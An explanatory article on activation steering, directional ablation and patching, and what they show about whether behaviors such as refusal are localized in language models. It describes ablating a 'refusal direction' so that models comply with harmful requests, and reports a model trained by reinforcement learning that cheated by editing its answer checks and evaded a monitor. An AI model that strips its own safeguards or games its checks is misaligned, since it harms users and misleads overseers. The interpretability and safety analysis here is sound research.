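# What steering directions show about whether behaviors are localized in language models

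## Steering, ablation and four meanings of "localized"

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a language model writes by altering its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). Partway through the computation, the researcher adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's intermediate results, or removes a component from them, and looks at how the output changes. In an early demonstration, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computed a vector for weddings and added it to GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector.

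Researchers have since steered more consequential behaviors in the same way, including refusal of harmful requests, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and truthfulness. Their success could suggest that each behavior sits in one small part of the model, which a developer could find and remove.

### The residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At every token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token, and each layer then adds to it twice. First an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms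 what it finds there and adds its result. If x is the vector at the start of a layer, then

x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

where the attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers pass information to later layers by adding to the stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless another layer deletes it. A change to the stream at one point can therefore reach every later layer.

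The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. No single coordinate has a special status, because rotating the whole space, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Elhage and colleagues estimate that in a 50-layer model, the neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one. Different pieces of information therefore have to share the space, which makes it risky to assume that a change along one direction affects only one thing.

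### Directions and differences in means

Single coordinates have no special meaning, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector of length one, written r̂, that specifies a mixture of the coordinates. Researchers measure how much of that mixture an activation x contains by taking the dot product r̂ᵀx, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results.

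The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to such a direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which linear directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. Steering requires only the weak version, and only for the behavior being steered.

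The commonest way to find a direction takes no training at all. The researcher collects one set of examples with the behavior and another without it, runs the model on both, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The difference-in-means direction is the average of the first set minus the average of the second:

r = mean of x with the behavior − mean of x without it

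Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs, so that accidental differences between any two prompts tend to cancel out. But averaging does not cancel differences that run through the whole dataset. If the examples with the behavior are also longer or more formal, the vector will contain some length or formality too. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, warn that this contamination can occur even when the target concept has its own direction.

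Suppose activations are two-dimensional, and their average is (4, 3) with the behavior and (1, −1) without it. Then r = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so scaling it to length one gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

### Adding a direction and erasing it

Activation addition puts a multiple of the vector into the residual stream:

x' = x + αr

The coefficient α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α pushes the activation away from the behavior. For example, the activation x = (2, 1) has a component along r̂ of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 1, the activation becomes (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), and its component rises to 7. With α = −1, it becomes (−1, −3), with a component of −3. For a given α, every activation moves by the same amount, wherever it started.

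Directional ablation takes out whatever lies along the direction and leaves the rest:

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

For the same x = (2, 1), the component along r̂ is again 2, so ablation removes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Here the size of the change depends on the input. An activation with a component of 10 would move five times as far, and one with a component of 0 would not move. Setting the component to zero also doesn't quite match activations without the behavior, whose average component is −0.2 in the example. In a real model the gap may be much larger.

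Researchers usually apply the two interventions in different places. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) adds its vector at one layer but ablates the direction at every layer, since a later layer could otherwise write it back. Addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior, and ablation gives evidence on whether it is necessary.

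Besides averaging, researchers can get directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network they train to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each of these directions is an SAE feature, and the autoencoder also gives a number for how strongly each feature is active on a given token (*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, 2026).

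### From one direction to one place

The inference under test is that if one direction steers a behavior, the model implements that behavior compactly. Bhattarai and Alhanai trace this inference to early successes with honesty, harmlessness and refusal, which seemed to show that models encode such properties in something close to a single dimension. Arditi and colleagues did most to popularize it by showing that a single refusal direction worked for both addition and ablation in each of 13 open chat models. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that many steering methods still assume one direction is enough to control a behavior.

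A vector can steer a behavior that depends on many parts of the model, just as a light switch controls wiring that runs through a whole house. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, noting that a direction that steers it need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Inferring localization from steering still has some appeal, because a vector of a few thousand numbers can change whole paragraphs of text, and the simplest explanation would be that the model contains one thing for the vector to switch.

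"Localized" covers several different claims. For instance, decoding a signal from a model is different from showing that the model uses it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that output actions, grades claims that a network "represents" something, from weak decodability (one can extract a correlated signal) through strong decodability (the same readout still works after controlled changes to the input) to steerability (the model acts on the signal). Two further claims matter for behaviors that someone may want to delete.

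| A behavior is | if | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| readable | a linear probe finds it in the activations | train a simple classifier on activations and check its accuracy on new examples |
| controllable | one vector turns it up or down | add or ablate the vector and measure the behavior |
| compactly carried | few components transmit it | restrict the effect to a small set of components and see how much survives |
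| cleanly removable | deleting a small part ends it on all inputs and harms nothing else | delete the part, then search widely for the behavior and for damage |

### Why the four come apart

A linear probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. Its accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) cautions that a readable signal may have no causal connection to the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap for a probe that separates true from false statements, breaking the probe into SAE features and ablating different groups of them. The features that aligned best with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove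 the model's behavior, and the researchers could tell the two apart only by intervening.

Control also doesn't show how many components are involved. The components are attention heads and MLPs, and a circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behavior. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how a refusal vector takes effect in three models. Letting the vector's influence through only 8% to 11% of the connections, with the rest held at their unsteered values, was enough to recover 85% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the three, that was about 900 of 8,790 connections. This is decent evidence that few components carry the steering effect. It is weaker evidence about refusal itself, because an ordinary refusal starts from a prompt rather than an injected vector and may also use other connections.

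Knowing where a model produces something is also a poor guide to whether a vector can change it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then calculates correctly from there. In all five models tested in full, the written sign usually overtook the alternative in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream flipped 13 of 14 errors on one task in Llama-3.3-70B. The same intervention flipped almost none in Phi-4, where the sign emerged just as reliably at the same late depth. The likely reason is that about 15 of Phi-4's layers write the sign redundantly, so the behavior has a clear location in depth but isn't carried compactly. Across ten combinations of model and task, the success rate ranged from 4% to 93%, even though a wrong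 sign is much simpler than a disposition such as sycophancy.

Successfully editing a fact in one layer also doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that editing weights in GPT-J could overwrite a fact even when the edited layers were not the ones where a standard tracing method had located it. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained only 0.1% of the variation in editing success.

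### Deleting a disposition

Clean removability is the claim that matters to anyone who wants to remove a disposition from a model, because a developer who has only reduced a behavior on the prompts they tested may ship a model that still has it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles in which the model also returned the code that checked its answer. An automatic monitor could catch only one way of cheating, replacing the check with a trivial one. When the researchers penalized every case the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating that way but learned to delete a constraint from the check instead, on about 26% of attempts. Anyone relying on the monitor could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

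Their own method builds the removable part in advance. They added two groups of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training updated only the neurons in the discard group. Before deletion, the model used the trivial check on up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the discard group, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. In a separate experiment with the larger Qwen3-32B, they prompted the finished model to cheat, and it never did. For comparison, they added a difference-in-means vector for cheating to Qwen3-8B during training on the puzzles and removed it afterwards, which reduced the cheating but did not end it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies a similar idea to knowledge. Unwanted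 material cannot update the weights that the developer means to keep, and the developer sets the remaining, dedicated weights to zero after training.

In both cases the researchers deliberately created a removable part. Ordinary training is not designed to create one, so whether a model has a removable part for refusal or sycophancy remains to be tested.

Steering most directly tests whether a behavior is controllable, because the researcher moves the activations along one direction and checks whether the behavior changes. The vector enters a channel that every later layer reads, so the result alone doesn't show how many components respond. Ablation erases a direction in that shared channel, not a part of the network, and it shows an effect only on the prompts the researcher tried. Researchers have to measure harm to other abilities separately. Wang and colleagues therefore require a useful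 intervention to control the target behavior reliably and to have little entanglement with other behaviors and general abilities.

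## What a successful intervention does and does not prove

Even if adding a direction makes a model refuse and ablating it stops the model from refusing, the direction may not be unique, since other directions might pass the same tests. Networks with different wiring can also give identical results.

### Two networks that pass the same tests

Suppose a model has two detectors for harmful requests, one that reacts to dangerous topics and one that reacts to hostile wording. The first writes its result along an axis u of the residual stream, and the second writes along an orthogonal axis w. Typical harmful requests trigger both detectors and produce the activation (1, 1). Harmless requests produce (0, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 1). Now take two networks that read these activations by different rules:

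- Network 1 refuses if u + w ≥ 1.
- Network 2 refuses if u ≥ 0.4 or w ≥ 0.4.

| Intervention | Resulting activation | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add (1, 1) to a harmless input (0, 0) | (1, 1) | refuses | refuses |
| ablate the (1, 1) direction on (1, 1) | (0, 0) | complies | complies |
| ablate the (1, 1) direction on (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | complies | refuses |
| ablate u alone on (1, 1) | (0, 1) | refuses | refuses |

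A researcher who tried only the first two interventions could not tell the networks apart. Both networks normally refuse a request that triggers only one detector, (1, 0), but they respond differently after ablation. Ablation removes (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (0.5, −0.5). The sum is now zero, so network 1 complies. But u is 0.5, still above the threshold of 0.4, so network 2 refuses.

Ablation turns any activation (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). These two numbers sum to zero, so in network 1 ablation ends refusal on every input. The direction is a bottleneck there because both detectors feed into it and the decision depends on nothing else. In network 2, refusal survives whenever a and b differ by at least 0.8. A researcher would miss this if every harmful request in the test set triggered both detectors equally, and would report that ablation removes refusal completely when it does so only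 on some inputs.

Even a true bottleneck can have many sources. Ablating u alone leaves (0, 1), and both networks still refuse because the other detector is enough. The first detector still plays a part, since it causes refusal by itself on (1, 0). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same problem with logic gates. If a component switches on when either A or B is on, corrupting A alone has no effect, while restoring A alone in a corrupted run brings the output back. If the component needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, and restoring only one does not repair it. Researchers who rely on one kind of experiment can therefore miss components that matter.

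The direction (1, 1) isn't unique either. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) to a harmless request causes refusal in both networks, although these two vectors are orthogonal. Ablation also works with other directions. In network 1, erasing the direction (0.96, 0.28), which is 29 degrees away from (1, 1), turns the activation (1, 1) into about (−0.19, 0.65), whose coordinates sum to 0.46, so the network no longer refuses.

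*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires stronger evidence to claim that a circuit has been found. Restoring an internal state should bring the behavior back, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. The book also warns of the two problems in network 2, that several circuits can implement one behavior and that a dataset can be too narrow to expose them.

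### Other vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are never unique. They start from an approximation. For weak steering, the change in the model's output scores is roughly proportional to the vector v that the researcher adds:

change in scores ≈ αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give how much each output score changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. The null space of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0. Adding any of them to v leaves the steering effect unchanged, because J(v + n) = Jv. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v, so observing the outputs cannot single out v.

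The algebra is correct, but it is weaker evidence against the original direction than it may seem. All the vectors in this family share the same component outside the null space, and that component produces the entire effect. If there were a third axis that neither toy network read, adding (1, 1, 5) would cause refusal just as (1, 1, 0) does, but that would hardly be evidence against (1, 1, 0). Vectors that work through different components, like (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the toy networks, would be stronger evidence against the original direction, and optimization has found distinct directions for refusal.

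The null space may also be too small to support the argument. J changes with the prompt, so an inert vector must leave the output unchanged on every prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after layer 8 and found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of the dimensions in one of their models are inert, because activations barely varied along them over 200 prompts. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 199 dimensions. Steering along a direction may also change the output even if activations barely vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't proved that the directions with little variation are the ones that don't affect the output.

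Their main experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct toward five traits, including formality and truthfulness, using difference-in-means vectors from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector of length one, orthogonal to v, and used classifiers to score the outputs on 100 new prompts. The difference in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Both are below 0.2, their threshold for a negligible effect.

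A random vector of length one is a small disturbance if v is much longer. A separate test used an orthogonal vector as long as v and compared the model's next-token scores directly. This time the extra vector changed the scores a lot, by 85% to 105% as much as steering had in Qwen and by 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this as support, because replacing v with a random vector of equal length shifted the scores more. The ratio of the smaller shift to the larger ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. But geometry alone would produce a similar ratio, even with no equivalence. Replacing v removes one change and introduces another, and two unrelated changes of equal size combine to √2 times the size of either one. The expected ratio is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is within Qwen's range of 0.67 to 0.73.

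Near-equal effects could also mean that neither vector did much. This is a particular worry for the comparison of the difference-in-means vector with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet Cohen's d stayed below 0.27 for all ten combinations of model and trait.

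A principal component has no built-in sign, so the method could just as easily return its negative. Unless Venkatesh and Kurapath oriented each component, strong steering should have pushed some traits the wrong way and produced large differences. The ten differences are small, as one would expect if steering barely moved the classifiers' scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their vectors shift behavior reliably, but the effect sizes in their tables compare steered outputs only with one another.

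Random vectors are usually poor substitutes for a real steering direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested vectors that move a model's answer from one concept to another, and random vectors of the same length had much less effect in all four models. The uniqueness objection is useful mainly as a warning about interpreting a whole vector, since some of its components may contribute nothing to the steering. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors therefore doesn't prove that they work in different ways.

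### Pathways the network does not normally use

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Subspace patching copies only the component of that state along a chosen direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that a subspace patch can produce exactly the expected change in output through a route the network never uses without the patch.

Their example is a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

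0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and replace its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from the run on x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). These components are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But the third neuron still has the value 1, and the patch changed the output by using the variation in the first neuron to change the value of the second.

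Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability mainly to attention heads that transmit the order of the two names, and had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little. They searched that MLP anyway, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way.

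Patching along a direction found in an MLP layer's activations reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP state raised it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore shrank the reduction to 13.5%. Patching along a direction trained in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after a similar removal.

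In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, objected to calling this an illusion. They noted that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that a component that consistently removes half of the preference is important, since three such components together would flip the answer.

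Wu and colleagues also applied the diagnostic test to the third neuron, which carries the signal in the toy network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching with the original vector raises it to 5. The test therefore makes the correct direction look illusory too.

This counterexample depends on the vector's length. When the vector is scaled to length one, as in the original experiments, it moves the output all the way to 5, although a footnote in the reply predicts a larger loss. But with the same scaling, the illusory direction also passes the test. The part of any direction that affects the output is a multiple of (0, 2, 1), so the toy network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the network's axes would make the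 illusory direction the meaningful one.

A successful intervention on an MLP may not prove that the MLP stores the information being changed. The evidence for this comes from GPT-2 and assumes that MLPs and attention heads are real units of the computation. In one experiment, researchers replaced an MLP's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect than before. That result is particularly hard to explain if the MLP stores the order of the names in the prompt.

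Both groups found the signal in the residual stream, where the direction that Wu and colleagues trained changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time. A direction trained on any single attention head in layer 8 never worked, and the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time. This is a real example of a bottleneck with many sources, because one direction carries information that no single head supplies.

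Most steering vectors also act on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem because earlier components cannot bypass the stream. Averaging gives some further protection. In the three-neuron network, the difference in means between the two inputs is (4, 0, 4), so adding it does not change the dormant neuron. A direction trained to have a large effect lacks this protection. Large values of α can still push activations well outside their normal range, and ablation can switch on normally inactive features, as it does for refusal.

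### When a part moves the output more than the whole

Patching along a trained direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the states in the two runs, and let g be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. To a first approximation, copying the whole state changes the output by

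gᵀΔ

and copying only the component along a unit direction d changes it by

(gᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

For a complete set of orthogonal directions, the partial effects add up to the total effect. One partial effect can therefore exceed the total only if the others combined move the output in the opposite direction.

For instance, let Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the output by 1. The direction halfway between the two vectors is about (0.924, 0.383), and patching along it changes the output by 1.307 × 0.924 ≈ 1.207. The orthogonal direction contributes −0.207. The effect of the halfway direction is larger than that of the whole state because the patch also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, even though that coordinate is the same in both runs. If g is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state doesn't change the output, while patching along the halfway direction changes it by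 0.5. Here the first coordinate is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, as in the three-neuron network.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where copying the whole state reproduces the other run's output exactly. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction had a larger effect than the whole state. DAS exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,096 of them, with a median effect 1.6 to 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. Changing only the objective, so that DAS was trained to match the whole-state effect, brought the median difference down to 3%, which shows that the usual objective caused most of the excess.

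One proposed reference for any trained direction is whole-state patching, which involves no training and so shows how much the network itself transmits through a given place. A study compared it with DAS at 18,221 places in six smaller models. At 4,300 of these, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of the changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, but they were large enough for a researcher to mistake an unused location for a used one.

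Comparing a direction's effect with the whole-state effect shows how large the direction's effect is, but it can't confirm that the direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction matches the whole-state effect exactly. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated exceeds the whole-state effect, with a reduction of 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

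Difference-in-means directions did well in this comparison. Patching along them produced 0.88 times the whole-state effect, summed over the places inside the network and leaving out one task. Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that their numbers don't carry over to steering or ablation, which they did not test. A patch copies a value that occurred in a real run, whereas someone who adds a steering vector can choose any strength. Still, a large effect from steering or ablation may also reflect how the researcher chose the intervention more than how the model produces the behavior.

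### Where information sits and where edits work

Researchers studying how models store facts encountered a related problem in 2023. The standard way to locate a fact was causal tracing, in which researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in a prompt about its location, until the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original internal state at one place and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Developers of editing methods had used the average results to decide which layers to change.

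Hase and colleagues tested this practice on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Tracing may have predicted success poorly in part because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict.

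The connection was also weak in other editing tasks, which included erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Across these tasks and four editing methods, adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success. Hase and colleagues concluded that using tracing to find where a model carries information is different from using editing to find where someone can override it.

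Work on subspace patching suggests that an edit can produce a false answer by creating a new pathway in a layer that never stored the true answer. Makelov and colleagues found that ROME's edits in the middle and later layers of GPT2-XL closely resembled an intervention along a single direction in the MLP. That intervention stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero.

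Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the test from facts to truthfulness. Following an earlier method, they used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding difference-in-means vectors at those heads made the model's answers more truthful and worked far better than adding vectors at 16 random heads. By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in the selected heads.

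The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. Random sets then often did as well as the selected one, and about as well as an edit to all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough by themselves, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Training may have created new ways to affect truthfulness instead of finding existing ones, so the experiment doesn't show that truthfulness is spread over all the heads. But it undercuts the inference from a successful edit to a location, because edits in many other places worked equally well.

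Later studies suggest that how well localization predicts the best layers to edit varies from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing predicted the best layers almost perfectly in LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.33 in Dream, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing had indicated.

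*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used localization to correct failures in AI agents by training only the layers it identified. In a Qwen model, this nearly matched ordinary fine-tuning while training 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. Results across five model families were mixed, and two rules for predicting where the approach would succeed both failed when tested on new families.

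Explaining a mechanism in more detail may be more useful than finding its location. Before measuring the effect of their sign intervention, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that it would work in some models and fail in others. Their explanation includes both redundant writing of the sign and layers that restore it after an intervention. They also found that the direction represents minus signs in general, not mistaken ones specifically, so it would be wrong to call it an "error direction" just because subtracting it corrected errors.

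A small trial may be the best way to predict whether an intervention will work. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared several ways of forecasting the results of steering in three models. Most of the predictive power came from the response to a weak version of the intervention, and information about where a signal was located added little. The forecasts scored between 0.80 and 0.83 on new examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

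## The single refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could cause harm, such as requests for help building a bomb. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 models, a single direction could turn refusal on or off. This finding is still the strongest case that a behavior is localized, and much of the later research on steering refusal starts from it.

### How the researchers found the direction

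The 13 models, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, a fixed series of tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. When the model reaches the template tokens after the instruction, it has processed the whole request but hasn't started to answer. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector at each of these tokens in every layer. For a model with 32 layers and five such tokens, this gives 160 candidate vectors.

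They then tested the candidates on separate validation prompts. Among the vectors that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and barely changed its predictions on harmless requests when ablated, they picked the one whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful requests.

In the final tests, the researchers ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position on 100 new harmful requests, and the models stopped refusing most of them. On 100 new harmless requests, they added the vector at a single layer, and the models began to refuse. Ablation changed scores on most standard benchmarks only slightly.

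The researchers added the difference-in-means vector at its original length, which moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one at the position where they measured both. They also added it at every other token position, including those in the reply, where a harmful request might not cause the same shift.

### Whether the direction is necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues showed that each model has at least one direction that passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. They chose the vector because it passed both tests on the validation prompts, so this result is unsurprising and doesn't establish that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Other candidates may have worked nearly as well. They describe the paper as an existence proof and say that their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best one.

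The result is informative because the search could have failed to find a candidate that passed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) ran a similar search on twelve closely matched models, made by chat-training each of three base models four separate times. In five of the twelve, no candidate met all the conditions, and the researchers had to drop the limit on how much the model's output could change on harmless prompts. Ablation still doubled the rate at which all twelve models complied with plainly harmful requests. It therefore seems easier to find a direction that affects refusal than one that affects refusal and little else.

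The necessity claim also depends on context. On a separate benchmark, Arditi and colleagues tested models with and without their default system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the conversation. After they removed the direction, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without the system prompt and 79.2% with it.

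The difference probably arises because Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful and unethical answers, whereas Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. If so, Llama-2 7B, like the second toy network in the previous section, can still refuse after ablation, in its case by following a written instruction. Some of the remaining 77% may be poor or irrelevant answers, not refusals, so the figure may overstate how much refusal survived. Still, the direction is necessary at most for refusals that the model makes without being told to.

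Ablating the direction everywhere is mathematically equivalent to editing the weights so that no matrix can write to the residual stream along that direction. This edit changes the token embeddings and the output of every attention and MLP module, so it doesn't identify any one of them as the place where refusal is stored.

There is some evidence that the direction matters only at certain depths. In an online discussion after publication, one of the paper's authors reported a test on Qwen 1.8B. Ablating the direction in layers 14 to 17 worked about as well as ablating it in all layers, while ablating it only after layer 17 did little. This suggests that a few layers in the second half of the model use the direction to determine whether it refuses. The test doesn't show which components in the earlier layers supply the signal, and it is a single check on the smallest of the 13 models.

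### Newer models

Most of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested date from 2023 and early 2024. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), whose title uses an informal name for removing refusal by ablation, compared four newer open models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B (both released in 2026), with their predecessors. In three of the four pairs, more refusals survived in the newer model. This could mean that newer models rely less on a single direction, but the edits were technically incomplete in four of the eight models, so the method may account for some of the difference.

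Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may also be harder to control with one vector. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that this reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. All of these tests require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't repeat them on the leading closed models.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

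The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of adding or ablating it. Arditi and colleagues caution that it may represent something else, such as "harm" or "danger", or may have no simple interpretation. Their data cannot settle the question because the model refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two groups could reflect the harm, the refusal or both.

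Whether the vector represents harm or refusal matters for localization. Ablating it might leave the model unable to detect a dangerous request if the vector represents harm. If it represents refusal, the model could still detect the danger but would no longer refuse, and much of what produces a refusal would remain intact.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two by studying mistakes made by chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, then checked whether the activations on these requests were closer to those on refused harmful requests or to those on accepted harmless ones.

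How the activations grouped depended on the token position. At the last token of the user's instruction, they grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model accepted was close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, just before the reply, they grouped by behavior, so the same request was close to harmless requests that the model accepted. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the template positions, where refusal seems to be the stronger signal.

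Grouping alone can't prove that the two signals are different, because the model's assessment of harm may have changed between the two positions, with the later assessment determining whether it refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template, and steered with each. Both made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which the two directions would have different effects.

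Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of harm, while the refusal direction produces a refusal without changing that judgment.

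The test shows that the two vectors have different effects. It is weaker evidence about the model's judgment under refusal steering, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. A vector that made refusal words more likely would produce "No" however the model assessed the request. When a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked what would happen without the two fixed answers, Zhao replied that the steered model sometimes still says something like "No" and sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer. Declining to answer doesn't show how the model assesses harm.

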